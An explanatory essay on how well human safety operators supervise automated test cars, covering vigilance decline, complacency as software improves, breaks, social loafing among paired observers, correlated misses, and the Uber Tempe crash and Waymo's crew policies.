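The example also assumes exceptionally good operators at the start, who miss only one failure in 100,000. If they missed one in 1,000, they would miss a failure every 10,000 miles with the early software. Testing the later software would then be ten times safer, even with its more relaxed operators. One miss in 1,000 already seems ambitious, given how many attentive drivers hit the obstacle on the test track. The valley may therefore be shallower than the example suggests, or may not exist for some programmes.

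Improvements in the software eventually outweigh any loss of attention, because the worst an operator can do is miss every failure. In the example, once the software fails less than once per million miles, testing is at least as safe as it was at the start, even if the operator is asleep. Before that point, arithmetic alone cannot show whether reduced attention has made a programme's testing less safe than it was at the start.

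The curves that Koopman and Osyk draw are hypothetical. The curve for operators who supervise relatively poorly includes a range where the test car is less safe than an ordinary car with a human driver, while a curve for better supervision does not. The curves illustrate a mechanism, and a developer who wanted to use them would have to measure how well its own operators supervise.

The mechanism implies that a low failure rate is not enough, and that operators must also be able to manage the failures that do occur. Harmless mistakes, such as hesitating at junctions or braking for shadows, frequently remind the operator to watch the car. If engineers fix these mistakes but leave a rare, dangerous error in place, the operator may relax even though that error is as likely as before. The overall failure rate would fall, but the rate of unmitigated failures could rise.

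Under this model, a developer that relaxes its requirements for operators as the software matures does so at the wrong time, at least until the software on its own approaches the safety of a human driver. Favaro and colleagues raise a similar concern about the suggestion in industry guidance that test drivers of late-stage prototypes may need less specialised training. They accept that these drivers may need less training on the software's limitations, but warn that a more proficient car also gives its driver less to do.

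### Whether car errors and operator errors are independent

Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, is more hopeful about the same multiplication. In *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, he argues that the car's errors and its safety driver's should be reasonably independent, so a developer could estimate how often each goes wrong and predict how safe they are together. His standard is that the test car should put the public at no more risk than an ordinary driver delivering pizza.

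Templeton notes that Google once reported that its cars needed help every 80,000 miles, while Uber's figure was reportedly 13 miles. He puts police-reported crashes at about one per 500,000 miles of human driving. Suppose that every failure would cause such a crash unless the operator intervened, which overstates the danger. To match human drivers, operators in Uber's cars could miss only about one failure in 38,000, while those in Google's cars could miss one in six. If operators were equally likely to miss a failure however often failures occurred, Google's cars would be about 6,000 times safer to test.

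The operator's lapses could be independent of the car's failures within a single drive but not across years of development. Within a drive, independence requires that the operator is no more likely to miss something when the car fails than at any other time. Templeton expects operators to be less likely to miss something then, because complicated traffic is harder for the car but operators may concentrate more when they see it coming.

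The Linköping operators spent about 10% of their time on their phones at one of the six places the researchers examined, and hardly touched them at the others. This suggests that they chose an easy moment to use them. But they also skipped necessary checks when approaching junctions.

Darkness may have the opposite effect. In the simulator experiment by Lee and colleagues, drivers were less likely to react to hazards at night, and some software may also perform worse in the dark. Suppose an operator spends equal time driving by day and at night, and would miss one failure in 200 by day and one in 50 at night. The average over the whole shift is one in 80, but if nine out of ten failures happen at night, the operator will miss about one in 54. A developer who measured operators' attention without accounting for when the car fails would overestimate how many failures they catch.

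*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) states the general principle that a human driver's chance of handling a failure depends on the mix of failures the software produces. That mix changes as the software develops. A miss probability measured on last year's version may therefore be wrong for this year's, even if the operators are just as attentive.

Templeton does not really claim independence across years of development. He concedes that safety drivers become more complacent as the car improves, and he describes a possible "valley of danger" in which a system is good enough to cause complacency but still needs supervision. He suggests that ordinary cruise control avoids this because it needs the driver's help every few miles. His position is therefore closer to Koopman and Osyk's than the word "independent" implies. In practice, they disagree over how much the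 miss probability changes and whether a developer can safely treat it as constant.

Settling this would require measuring the probability that trained operators miss a failure at several failure rates, ideally with the same people on the same routes. A researcher could randomly assign operators to software that fails every 10, 100 or 1,000 miles, and keep them at it for weeks so that they had time to form expectations. If the miss probability was the same at every rate, it would be sound to treat it as constant. If it rose as failures became rarer, the researcher could see whether it rose faster than failures declined. To check independence within a drive, the researcher would also have to record the time of day, the traffic and the type of each failure.

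Measuring how often operators miss failures is difficult because it requires a large sample. If operators catch 300 failures in a row, we can be about 95% confident that they miss fewer than one in 100. At one failure every 1,000 miles, this takes 300,000 miles of driving. Confirming that the excellent operators in the earlier example miss only one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 failures, or 3 million miles in a car that fails every 10 miles.

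No published study seems to have made this comparison. California's disengagement records cover many companies and years, but they leave out the failures that nobody caught. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* cites an analysis by Banerjee and colleagues in which disengagements per mile fell as companies accumulated miles. Better software would produce this trend, but so would operators who had stopped noticing small errors, and the records cannot separate the two explanations. There is good evidence that operators check less when automation is reliable, but nobody has shown how quickly their probability of missing a failure rises in real testing.

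### Hours, breaks and rotation

Limits on shift length guard mainly against ordinary tiredness. Federal rules already limit truck drivers' hours in the United States, and Waymo notes that these rules affect its truck testing. For cars, Favaro and colleagues leave schedules largely to the companies that employ the operators. The Linköping operators reported little sleepiness on shifts of about eight hours, including commuting. This is somewhat reassuring about one well-run site with vehicles moving at walking or cycling speeds, but it does not establish how long a robotaxi operator can safely work in city traffic.

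There is better evidence that breaks help. Mackworth found that an interruption as slight as a telephone call could restore a participant's performance. In the Linköping study, operators' sleepiness rose by about one point on a nine-point scale during each hour of driving, but it was not significantly higher near the end of the shift than near the beginning, and they had taken a break in between. We would expect this result if breaks work, but the study did not compare operators with and without breaks, and with only eight operators, it could not rule out a modest build-up of fatigue.

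The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's baseline of a break every two hours may leave too long between breaks. Mackworth's sessions also lasted two hours, and much of the decline came in the first half hour. If his results transfer even roughly to driving, shorter spells at the wheel would help more than a shorter working day.

Waymo's framework adds breaks when an operator needs them. Operators rate their own sleepiness on the same nine-point scale, and a rating of 6 or more prompts them to consider a break and then rate themselves again. Supervisors do not use the ratings to judge performance, since this would encourage operators to exaggerate how alert they feel. Favaro and colleagues acknowledge that vigilance can decline well before a person feels sleepy, so the framework also offers breaks based on driver-facing cameras and remote staff who watch the footage.

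Employers can rotate operators' start times or their tasks. When start times have to change, Waymo recommends making each shift start later than the last, for example by two hours, because people sleep better this way than when shifts get earlier. Employers can also move tired operators to work off the road, which makes it easier for operators to admit they are tired. The Linköping operators spent about 40% of their working days driving ordinary buses and trams, which may have helped keep them alert, but they still missed many necessary glances.

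The Swedish results suggest that a fatigue management programme can send rested people to work and still have operators who do not look where they should. Waymo combines 20 practices, including training, surveys, monitoring and scheduling, because it considers no single one sufficient. Its researchers acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from tasks other than supervising advanced automation. The framework is a set of recommendations based on experience, and without a trial it is hard to know how many missed failures it prevents.

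### Giving the operator something to do

Jarosch, Kuhnt and colleagues, researchers at BMW and two German universities, expect people who supervise an automated car to experience passive fatigue, which comes from monotony and monitoring, instead of the active fatigue of manual driving. If too little stimulation causes passive fatigue, a small additional task should help.

In Waymo's framework, a voice prompt may ask the operator about current driving conditions after a certain time or distance without interaction with the car. The operator answers by pressing a button on the steering wheel. A missed or incorrect answer can trigger another prompt, and a second miss can lead to an alert or contact from support staff. The timing may vary so that experienced operators cannot predict it. Operators may ignore any prompt if driving safety requires it. Favaro and colleagues cite research in which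 tasks of this kind improved drivers' performance and mental state, but the benefit was short-lived, so the prompts recur.

A reasonable objection to extra tasks is that they could use up attention the operator needs for the road, if monitoring is already demanding, as participants in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* reported. The effect probably depends on where the task makes the operator look. A question about a cyclist ahead requires them to look at the road, unlike one about a dashboard display, which takes their eyes off it.

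Even a display made for supervision can mislead operators. The Linköping shuttles had a screen that showed what the vehicle had detected, and operators reasonably used it to anticipate hard braking. But obstacles that the sensors miss will not appear on the screen, so the more operators watch it, the less likely they are to spot those obstacles. Commenting aloud on the traffic, which Waymo's operators can do whenever they like, seems safer because it requires looking outside.

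Other researchers are trying conversation as a way to counter passive fatigue. In *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025), participants rode with a conversational agent in an automated car on a real road at up to 50 km/h. They could take their hands off the wheel as long as they were ready to take over when prompted. Safety operators have to notice failures without a prompt, so conversation that keeps a driver awake to respond to an alarm might still distract an operator from a failure. The consortium's rule that crews should talk only about the safe operation of the vehicle is more cautious, though crews lose any benefit ordinary conversation might have.

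Most of these measures keep operators awake and mentally active, but they do less to counter the belief that the car will handle problems on its own. The Tempe operator knew her route well, and a break would not have changed what she had learned from earlier trips. The test-track crashes suggest that warnings may not be enough either. Experiencing failures may be more persuasive. In the 1993 experiment, people kept checking the automation when its reliability changed from one period to the next. A developer cannot let its software get worse on public roads to keep operators alert, but it can regularly expose them to failures in a simulator or on a closed course.

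## Whether a second observer adds protection

Because any operator's attention sometimes lapses, a developer may assign a second person to watch. In theory, if two observers each miss one hazardous failure in 10 and their misses are independent, both will miss only one in 100. A single operator would have to miss a tenth as many failures to do as well. A third such observer would reduce the rate to one in 1,000.

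The observers' joint miss probability is the chance that they all miss the same failure. It equals the product of their individual miss probabilities only if they watch as carefully together as they do alone and don't tend to miss the same things. A developer can't assume either condition holds, because people often make less effort when someone else shares the job, and some hazards are hard for everyone to see.

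### Pairs in a simulated control room

The most direct test of two people monitoring the same automation without communicating is a Berlin study, *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016). Its 36 participants, all but one of them students, ran part of a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. They had to order chemicals, change the fluid in a cooling system, and monitor an automated system that controlled the reaction chambers.

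In each of 144 trials, the automated system reported the state of a chamber, such as a high temperature, and its planned response. Participants could check this report by clicking on the raw readings, and a full check required clicking on two. If they did nothing for five seconds, the chamber disappeared. The researchers led participants to believe the system was reliable but not perfect. It never failed, so the experiment measured how often people checked, not how many failures they caught.

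Some participants worked alone. The others shared responsibility for the checks with a partner at the next workstation, and knew that only the pair's combined result would count. Walls kept partners from seeing each other's screens, the researchers told them not to talk, and neither would learn what the other had found.

| | Trials fully checked | Trials not fully checked |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112.28 | 31.72 |
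| One member of a pair | 84.56 | 59.44 |
| A pair, counting a check by either member | 125.00 | 19.00 |
| Two independent people at the solo rate (calculated) | about 137 | about 7 |
| Two independent people at the paired rate (calculated) | about 119 | about 25 |

People working in pairs each checked about a quarter less than people working alone, a statistically significant difference. Together, the two checked more than one person alone, but this difference was not statistically significant.

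The last two rows are not from the paper. They estimate how many trials pairs would have checked if partners had skipped trials independently. People working alone checked 78% of the trials. If both partners had matched that rate, they would both have skipped about 5% of the trials, leaving 137 checked by at least one of them. People in pairs each checked only 59%, which gives 119 by the same calculation. The real pairs checked 125, so there is no sign that partners tended to skip the same trials. They fell short of 137 because each partner checked fewer trials than people working alone did.

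Psychologists call this social loafing, which means that people put less effort into a task when they share responsibility for it. Keeping the partners silent and apart did not prevent it, because each still knew about the other. Self-reports would not have revealed it, because people in pairs rated their own motivation and performance about the same as people working alone did.

The second person may still have helped. Pairs left 40% fewer trials unchecked than people working alone, and if the two groups were the same size there were only nine pairs, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. The trend over time is more discouraging, since a test shift lasts for hours. Pairs were clearly ahead for about the first eight minutes, but then people working alone checked slightly more as they got used to the task, people in pairs checked slightly less, and most of the advantage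 disappeared.

Earlier experiments had also found no clear advantage for crews over individuals. Cymek and colleagues cite Skitka and colleagues (2000), who found that teams were no less likely than individuals to miss a problem that automation had not flagged, or to follow automation when it was wrong. Skitka's team did not record how much each person monitored, so loafing is only one possible explanation. Mosier and colleagues (2001) found no obvious benefit among aircrews.

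*Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine experiments of this kind, found by searching every industry except healthcare. Two were about aviation, three were about chemical manufacturing, and four were psychology studies of proofreading and visual search. None found that two people detected errors better than one. The review probably includes some of the experiments already mentioned, so it is not entirely separate confirmation. Nine studies, mostly of fair quality, also cannot rule out a moderate benefit. But high-hazard industries rely heavily on two-person checks, and, as Watson and Sides point out in *Check Mate*, there is little evidence to support their confidence.

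### Individual feedback

If people loaf because nobody can tell who did the work, making each person's work visible should reduce loafing. Cymek tested this in two further experiments, reported in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), which used the same type of monitoring task, but this time the automation did fail. Some pairs expected the researchers to evaluate only the team, while others expected feedback on their individual performance afterwards.

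Pair members who expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and together they did no better than one person. Those who expected individual feedback checked about as often and found about as many failures as people working alone, so together they did better than one person.

A 25% drop cancels the benefit of a partner only if a person working alone would catch at least about 89% of failures. If a person working alone catches 90%, someone who catches a quarter fewer catches 67.5%, and two such people working independently catch 89.4% between them, slightly less than one person alone. If a person working alone catches only 60%, two loafing partners catch about 70%, which is still an improvement. Loafing is therefore most likely to cancel the benefit when the individual observers are good, as safety operators should be.

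The participants' performance improved when they expected feedback but had not yet received any. Expectation may be enough over 48 minutes, but an operator who hears nothing for three months will presumably stop expecting any. Actual feedback is also harder to give on the road than in a laboratory, where the researcher knows about every failure. A developer can tell an observer about a missed failure only if somebody has found it in the recordings or staged it.

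What observers know about each other's work also matters. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) describes an experiment by Cymek and Manzey (2022) in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. The second person could see that the first rarely made a mistake. Over time the second person checked less often, and so missed more of the defects the first had let through than people who did all the checking themselves. Hiding each checker's results from the other, known as blinding, should prevent this reaction. But the checkers would still know they had a partner, which was enough to cause loafing in the 2016 experiment.

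People can also miss more when their partner is a robot. In the main experiment in *Lean back or lean in?*, participants searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for defects. The pictures were blurred except inside a small window that participants moved with a mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board they examined. Some participants worked alone, while others received boards that a robot had supposedly inspected and marked first. The robot was right for three-quarters of the session, then missed five defects. Participants who worked with the robot found 3.3 of the five on average, compared with 4.2 for those who worked alone.

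Both groups uncovered almost all of each board and took their time. The researchers suggest that people working with the robot looked just as much but paid less attention to what they saw. The robot's marks may also have drawn attention away from the unmarked defects, which would not really be loafing. In either case, measuring only where people looked would not have revealed the problem. Similarly, a gaze monitor in a test car would not detect an operator who watches the road but relies on a colleague to think about what is happening.

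It's unclear how much loafing to expect from professional operators. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, the circuit-board researchers say that loafing is hard to reproduce in a laboratory because participants know they are being watched. One of them, Linda Onnasch, expects a much greater loss of motivation in long, routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback. But unlike a student in an experiment, a safety operator who skips a check may be hurt in a crash, lose the job or face prosecution. These risks should discourage deliberate loafing, although they did not stop the Tempe operator from using her phone.

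### When more people make things worse

An economic model can show how loafing and redundancy offset each other. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, imagines *n* people who independently guard a system against errors. An error that nobody finds causes a crash, and everyone on the team is punished. Each person chooses how carefully to watch, and so chooses a personal miss probability *m*, to keep the following sum as low as possible:

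chance of an error × joint miss probability × punishment + cost of the effort needed to reach *m*

Each additional observer lowers the chance that an error goes unnoticed, so each person has less to gain from effort and relaxes a little. Whether the team becomes more reliable depends on how quickly the effort required of each person rises as they try to miss fewer errors.

Cheng's equations imply that team size makes no difference if halving one's miss probability always takes the same additional effort, whether from one in 10 to one in 20 or from one in 100 to one in 200. For example, if a person alone would choose to miss one failure in 100, two people would each choose to miss one in 10, and three about one in five, so the team would still miss one in 100. Extra people help if each halving takes more effort than the last, and do harm if it takes less.

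Watching the road more closely probably does take steeply more effort as attention increases, because an operator who already looks ahead all the time has little left to improve. This is a reason to expect a second observer to help somewhat, even if both people relax. The model also treats all inattention as a choice. But operators do not choose to daydream or get sleepy the way they choose to pick up a phone, and a colleague can cover for these involuntary lapses unless both people have them at once.

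The political scientist Scott Sagan made the best-known argument against adding people in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites, and Sagan warned that this could backfire. According to Cymek and colleagues, he calculated that if every additional person reduced each individual's reliability by about 15%, teams of two or three would be more reliable than one person, but reliability would fall as teams grew larger, eventually below that of one person.

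The exact turning point depends on how reliable people are to begin with. Suppose one person catches 90% of failures, and each additional person lowers everyone's rate by 15 percentage points. One person misses 10%. Two people, at 75% each, jointly miss 6.3%, three miss 6.4%, four miss 9.2% and five miss 16.8%. A test car rarely has room for a team large enough for Sagan's argument to matter. Adding a second person helps in this example, but it reduces the chance of missing a failure by little more than a third, not by the nine-tenths it would if both still caught 90%.

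Loafing is only one of Sagan's three mechanisms. The other two, described in Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008), are common-mode errors, in which one fault brings down all the components together, and overcompensation, in which extra protection encourages people to take more risks. An aircraft with more engines is less likely to lose all its power, but more likely to have an engine fire, which can bring down the whole aircraft. Similarly, a second person in a test car can cause a failure, for example by distracting the operator at the wrong moment. A developer who feels safer with two people on board may also send out less mature software. In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation of a guard force, common-mode errors made security worse as the number of guards rose, and loafing added to the damage, but overcompensation alone did not make security worse.

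Ghaffarzadegan cites two objections to Sagan's argument. Yellman thinks it overstates the pitfalls of redundancy, and Apostolakis doubts that an extra guard counts as redundancy at all, since one guard alone may not be able to do the whole job. Apostolakis's objection also applies to a co-driver with no pedals, who can notice every failure but still depends on the operator to prevent the crash. Multiplying the two people's miss probabilities therefore exaggerates the protection, even if neither person loafs.

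### Hazards that are hard for everyone

Even two diligent observers working independently will miss some of the same hazards, because some hazards are harder to see than others. The mathematics behind this comes from software engineering. In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make flight-control software more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and choosing the output by vote. In the NASA report *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) asked whether versions written independently would also fail independently.

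For each input *x*, they defined θ(*x*) as the proportion of programmers whose version would fail on it. A later paper, *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of FaultTolerant Software*, describes θ(*x*) as the difficulty of the input. For observers, θ(*x*) would be the chance that an observer picked at random misses hazard *x*. If two observers watch separately, the chance that both miss that hazard is θ(*x*) squared. Averaging over all hazards gives:

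joint miss probability = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the probability that both observers would miss a hazard if their misses were independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every hazard is equally hard to detect. When difficulty varies, two observers drawn from the same population miss more hazards together than they would if their misses were independent, however strictly they are kept apart.

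Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins, tossed together under one of two equally likely sets of conditions. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under the first set and 60% under the second. Each therefore lands tails half the time overall, so if the tosses were independent, both coins would land tails 25% of the time. They actually do so 26% of the time, the average of 16% under the first set and 36% under the second. Neither coin affects the other, and the increase comes only from their shared conditions.

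The difference could be much larger with road hazards. Suppose an observer has a 1% chance of missing each hazard in 90% of cases, and a 50% chance in the other 10%. A single observer then misses 5.9% of hazards overall.

| Observers | Joint miss probability if misses were independent | Joint miss probability with these hazards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 2 | 0.35% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 0.02% | 1.3% |
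| 4 | 0.001% | 0.6% |

If the two observers' misses were independent, adding the second would make the test about 17 times safer. With these hazards, it makes the test little more than twice as safe, because nearly all the failures that both observers miss belong to the difficult tenth, and each additional observer catches only half of those that remain.

Eckhardt and Lee found that assuming independent failures can overstate the protection from redundant software. In one of their examples, a single version failed on about two inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five versions would be wrong less than once in a billion inputs, but if some inputs were harder than others, it would take 17 versions to reach that rate. The reasoning applies to test cars, but the figures do not, because Eckhardt and Lee had to make up the distribution of difficulty, which nobody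 had measured, and because either of two observers can raise the alarm without a majority.

In the Tempe crash, a second person in the front seat could have done a lot to keep the operator from looking at the phone. But even an attentive operator might not have noticed the pedestrian on that curve, and a second person would have had the same difficulty.

Observers also share the difficulty of time pressure. In the earlier example, about 9% of ordinary drivers take over too late when they have 3.5 seconds, 25% when they have 2.7 seconds and 60% when they have 1.9 seconds. If a third of failures leave each amount of time, one person is too late for 31% of them. Two people who can both brake, and whose reaction times are independent, would both be too late for 14%. That figure would be 10% if every failure were equally urgent and one person were still too late for 31%.

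This suggests choosing a second observer who finds different hazards difficult. Suppose the second observer watches a thermal image, which makes pedestrians easy to see in the dark but makes some other hazards as hard to see as those pedestrians are for the first observer. Each observer still misses 5.9% of hazards overall and finds a tenth of them difficult, but the two tenths do not overlap. The probability that both miss a hazard falls to about 0.11%, which is lower than independence predicts. Seating two people in separate compartments behind the same windscreen would reduce joint misses far less. These numbers are invented, but a developer should probably consider what the second person can see before considering whether the two can talk.

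### Separate observers or a crew that talks

Observers who confer can pass on their mistakes, which is the case for keeping them from talking. Hospitals face the same problem because they often require two nurses to check a drug before giving it. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* describes an independent double check as one in which two people check separately, without knowing each other's result, and argues that they are unlikely to make the same mistake. That is reasonable for a slip of arithmetic, but less so for a badly printed label, which is equally hard for both to read.

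Hospitals seldom manage this independence. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, cites observations by Westbrook and colleagues that even where nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most of the rest, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. Another review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found too little evidence to say that two checkers are better than one, partly because most studies did not establish whether the checks were independent. Because independent checks are so rare, the hospital evidence mostly shows that influenced checks do little good, and leaves open how much independent ones would help.

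In the newest direct comparison, *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs for 32 minutes to spot misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. Participants were also more accurate when they only had to match information than when they had to analyse it. Supervising a car is closer to analysis, because the operator has to predict what the software is about to do. The study compared two ways of working in pairs, so it can't show whether either was better than one person working alone.

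People can also influence each other without speaking. Ghaffarzadegan describes pluralistic ignorance, in which bystanders in an unclear situation assume that nothing is wrong because nobody else looks worried. A co-driver who sees a pedestrian may glance at the operator, see a calm face, and conclude that the operator has noticed, when the operator may be calm because they haven't seen the pedestrian. Observers in separate places cannot make this mistake because they cannot see each other.

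In *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, Templeton argues for a crew that does talk. He writes that Google popularised the two-person arrangement, which it adapted from teams in the DARPA Grand Challenge, a US government competition for driverless vehicles. One person sits behind the wheel and watches the road, while the other mostly watches the software but looks up fairly often. If the driver wants to look away or shift in their seat for a couple of seconds, the second person can watch the road and shout about anything urgent. Templeton argues that even breaks this short are good for someone doing monotonous work, and that solo drivers take them anyway. Company also makes the job less boring, and he thinks a driver sitting next to a colleague is unlikely to zone out completely.

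He expects each of the two people to be more attentive because of the other, which is the opposite of loafing, so his argument does not depend on them missing different things. He offers no measurements to support this, but it is plausible because a co-driver can see straight away when the operator picks up a phone, whereas walls kept participants in the Berlin laboratory from seeing each other's screens. People loaf less when others can tell what they are doing. Separating observers stops them from influencing each other, but it also removes this supervision, which a developer would have to replace with individual feedback.

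While the driver takes a break and looks away, the car has only one observer, who may have no brake. Templeton limits the practice to relatively safe situations, which makes it a reasonable tradeoff for keeping the driver fresh, but those seconds don't count as double supervision.

A co-driver's warning also takes time to have an effect. After the curve in Tempe, a co-driver would have had to notice the pedestrian, realise that the car was not slowing and speak, in the same 1 to 1.8 seconds that the operator had for noticing and deciding. A warning helps most when a failure develops slowly or the operator is not looking at the road. A co-driver could have told the Tempe operator to look up before there was any emergency.

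Talking crews and separate observers therefore seem to protect against different problems. A colleague in the next seat is good at keeping the operator awake and off the phone, while someone who judges the road separately is better at catching what the operator has looked at but misjudged. A crew might get some of both benefits by letting observers warn each other but not reassure each other. "Cyclist on the left" adds information, but "it's seen him" may lead a colleague to stop checking. Nobody seems to have tested such a rule, and the consortium's guidance would permit both remarks because it allows talk about the safe operation of the vehicle.

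These experiments involved chemical plants, trains, circuit boards and drugs, and none of the nine studies in the 2023 review involved driving. They therefore offer only indirect evidence about separate observers in test cars. A road trial would need at least three groups: operators alone, operators with a co-driver who can talk to them, and operators with a second observer who cannot. It would also have to vary whether observers expected individual feedback, because otherwise loafing could hide the benefit of separation. If each observer kept a separate log, the overlap between the two logs could also help to estimate how many failures both people missed.

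### The cost of a second brake

A second observer who can brake does not have to wait for the operator to react. Driving instructors often have their own brake pedal for the same reason. But anyone who can brake will sometimes do so when there is no need, so giving brakes to two people leads to more unnecessary braking.

Suppose that each observer misses one failure in 10 and makes one needless stop every 1,000 miles, and that one observer's misses and needless stops are independent of the other's.

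| Who can stop the car | Chance of missing a failure | Needless stops per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| One observer | 10% | 1,000 |
| Either of two observers | 1% | About 2,000 |
| Two observers, only if both agree | 19% | Close to none |

Requiring the safety operator and the second observer to agree before braking nearly eliminates needless stops but almost doubles the chance of missing a failure, so it makes no sense for emergency braking. Letting either of them brake alone nearly eliminates missed failures but almost doubles the chance of a needless stop.

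Whether the additional stops are justified depends on how often the car fails. If it fails hazardously once every 10,000 miles, there are 100 failures per million miles. Over that distance, the second brake catches nine failures that the first observer would have missed and adds about 1,000 needless stops, or about 110 for each additional failure caught. The second brake then does more good than harm unless one needless stop in 110 is as harmful as a missed failure. Most needless stops presumably only annoy the driver behind, so the second brake seems worthwhile at this failure rate. If the software improves until it fails once every 100,000 miles, there are about 1,100 needless stops for each additional failure caught, and the benefit is less clear.

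Shared blind spots reduce the number of extra failures that a second observer catches, but they may also reduce the number of unnecessary stops the observer adds. If both people would brake for a plastic bag blowing across the road, for example, the car still stops only once. Loafing may have a similar effect, since someone who relies on a colleague to brake will probably stop the car less often, whether or not a stop is necessary.

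When a test car stops needlessly, a driver behind may not stop in time, and hard braking can injure the people on board, as the injuries Transdev reported among its test drivers show. Each needless stop also interrupts automated driving, so engineers have to simulate what the software would have done next. No study cited here measures how often trained observers stop a car without cause, so it is difficult to say how much these stops offset the benefit of a second brake.

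A developer could let the second observer sound an alarm and leave the braking to the operator. This would avoid some needless stops, but it would also delay the necessary ones. Even a quick response takes 0.87 seconds, and a car going 44 mph covers about 56 feet in that time.

Templeton also considers having a machine raise the alarm, using a separate collision detector that beeps when it senses something ahead. He points out that such a detector will generally be worse than the car's own system, since the developer would otherwise use it to drive the car, so it may raise too many false alarms. He also worries that operators will look away because they expect a beep. The circuit-board experiment supports this worry, since participants missed twice as many defects when a reliable machine had checked first, even though they kept looking.

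## How safety-operator arrangements compare

How much protection a safety-operator arrangement gives depends on who can brake or steer, how long that takes, and what that person can see. A second observer who spots a failure, for example, still needs some way to stop the car. Most test cars have carried an operator at the wheel, either alone or with a co-driver. Some developers have instead put a monitor in the passenger seat, supervised the car remotely, or sent another car to follow it. Automatic emergency braking can back up any of these arrangements.

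### One person in front or two

An operator at the wheel can steer and brake directly, with no delay beyond their own reaction time. But if a lone operator stops watching, nobody else on board can take over. A co-driver only partly solves this, because co-drivers usually have no pedals and have other work to do.

Jalopnik's *Almost Everyone Uses Two People For Testing Autonomous Cars Except Uber* describes how companies divided the work in 2018. The car magazine contacted all 52 companies with California testing permits within days of the Tempe crash, and most of those that replied used two people in each car. At Ford and its partner Argo AI, the passenger monitored the driving system on a laptop. Toyota's passenger watched a display of what the car detected and talked constantly with the driver. Nissan's second person was an engineer, who might sit in the back. These are the companies' own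 accounts, given just after a fatal crash, and those that did not reply may have worked differently.

A co-driver with a laptop watches the road only part of the time. According to the NTSB, the Tempe operator looked down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. If a co-driver had looked at a laptop for half of that time, independently of when the operator looked down, nobody would have been watching the road for 17% of it. The actual share might have been lower, since a co-driver would probably have objected to the phone.

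### Uber's move to a single operator

Uber still put two people in each car when the Tempe operator joined in June 2017. One sat at the wheel, ready to take over. The other, called an event tagger, followed the car's path on a laptop and noted anything unusual. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to one person, after installing a tablet that made the notes easier to enter. The company told NTSB this was an operational decision that let it put more test vehicles on the road. The Tempe operator started as a tagger and began training as a sole operator on 25 October, less than five months before the crash.

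Spreading the same staff over more cars increases the risk in two ways. Suppose a pair misses one hazardous failure in 25 and a lone operator misses one in 10. If a developer splits its pairs and runs twice as many cars, operators would miss 2.5 times as many failures per mile and the fleet would drive twice as many miles, so they would miss five times as many failures a day.

The move to one operator per car also weakened Uber's checks on its operators. Cameras faced the operators, but managers usually looked at the footage only after someone reported a possible violation. Uber encouraged operators to report one another, but an operator driving alone had no colleague in the car to report phone use. Nobody reported the Tempe operator, and investigators found no evidence that Uber had reviewed any video of her before the crash.

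The NTSB said a second operator could detect hazards and remind the first of their responsibilities. It concluded that removing the second operator increased the demands on the remaining one and reduced the redundancy that would have minimised the risks of testing. It did not test whether a second operator would have prevented the crash. In its statement of probable cause, it named the operator's distraction and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, oversight and protection against complacency as contributing factors, but did not mention the size of the crew.

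Uber returned to two people per car when it resumed testing in December 2018. The one in the driver's seat now only watched the road and took over in emergencies, while the passenger handled the tablet and acted as a second observer. Both trained to communicate with each other. Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. Before the crash, it had allowed up to ten hours of driving and required a break only after four and a half.

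The NTSB said that Uber began to address its deficiencies in oversight by adding a second operator and monitoring operators' attention in real time. Uber also lowered its vehicles' speeds, rewrote its software and restricted testing to a one-mile loop, so its later record could not show how much the second operator contributed.

### Waymo's rule for when one is enough

Waymo had also begun using single operators, in 2015, after six years and a million miles of testing. In 2018 it told Jalopnik that it used them only in vehicles with validated hardware and software. It used pairs when testing new hardware or software, or when driving in new cities or on new types of road.

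Validated software is a better reason for using a lone operator than Uber's simpler tablet, because it should fail less often, while the tablet reduces the tagger's workload without making the car safer. Suppose that new software fails once every 10,000 miles and a pair misses one failure in 25, or four per million miles. If validated software fails once every 100,000 miles, a lone operator could miss four failures in 10 and still miss no more per million miles than the pair.

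The weakness of Waymo's rule is that it removes the companion when the car is reliable, which is when the operator is most likely to become complacent. Even then, two people in the car might be safer than one.

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2018 survey, so it is unclear how many developers use pairs in 2026. Tesla's recent practice, which is better documented, is to use one monitor per car or none.

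### Automatic emergency braking as a machine observer

Automatic emergency braking works like a second observer with its own brake. The Volvo in Tempe came with a system that used radar and a camera to detect vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and large animals. It could sound a warning, then brake if the driver did nothing. Its software for assessing what was in the car's path was separate from Uber's. That would have mattered because Uber's sensors detected the pedestrian in time, but Uber's software failed to predict where she was going.

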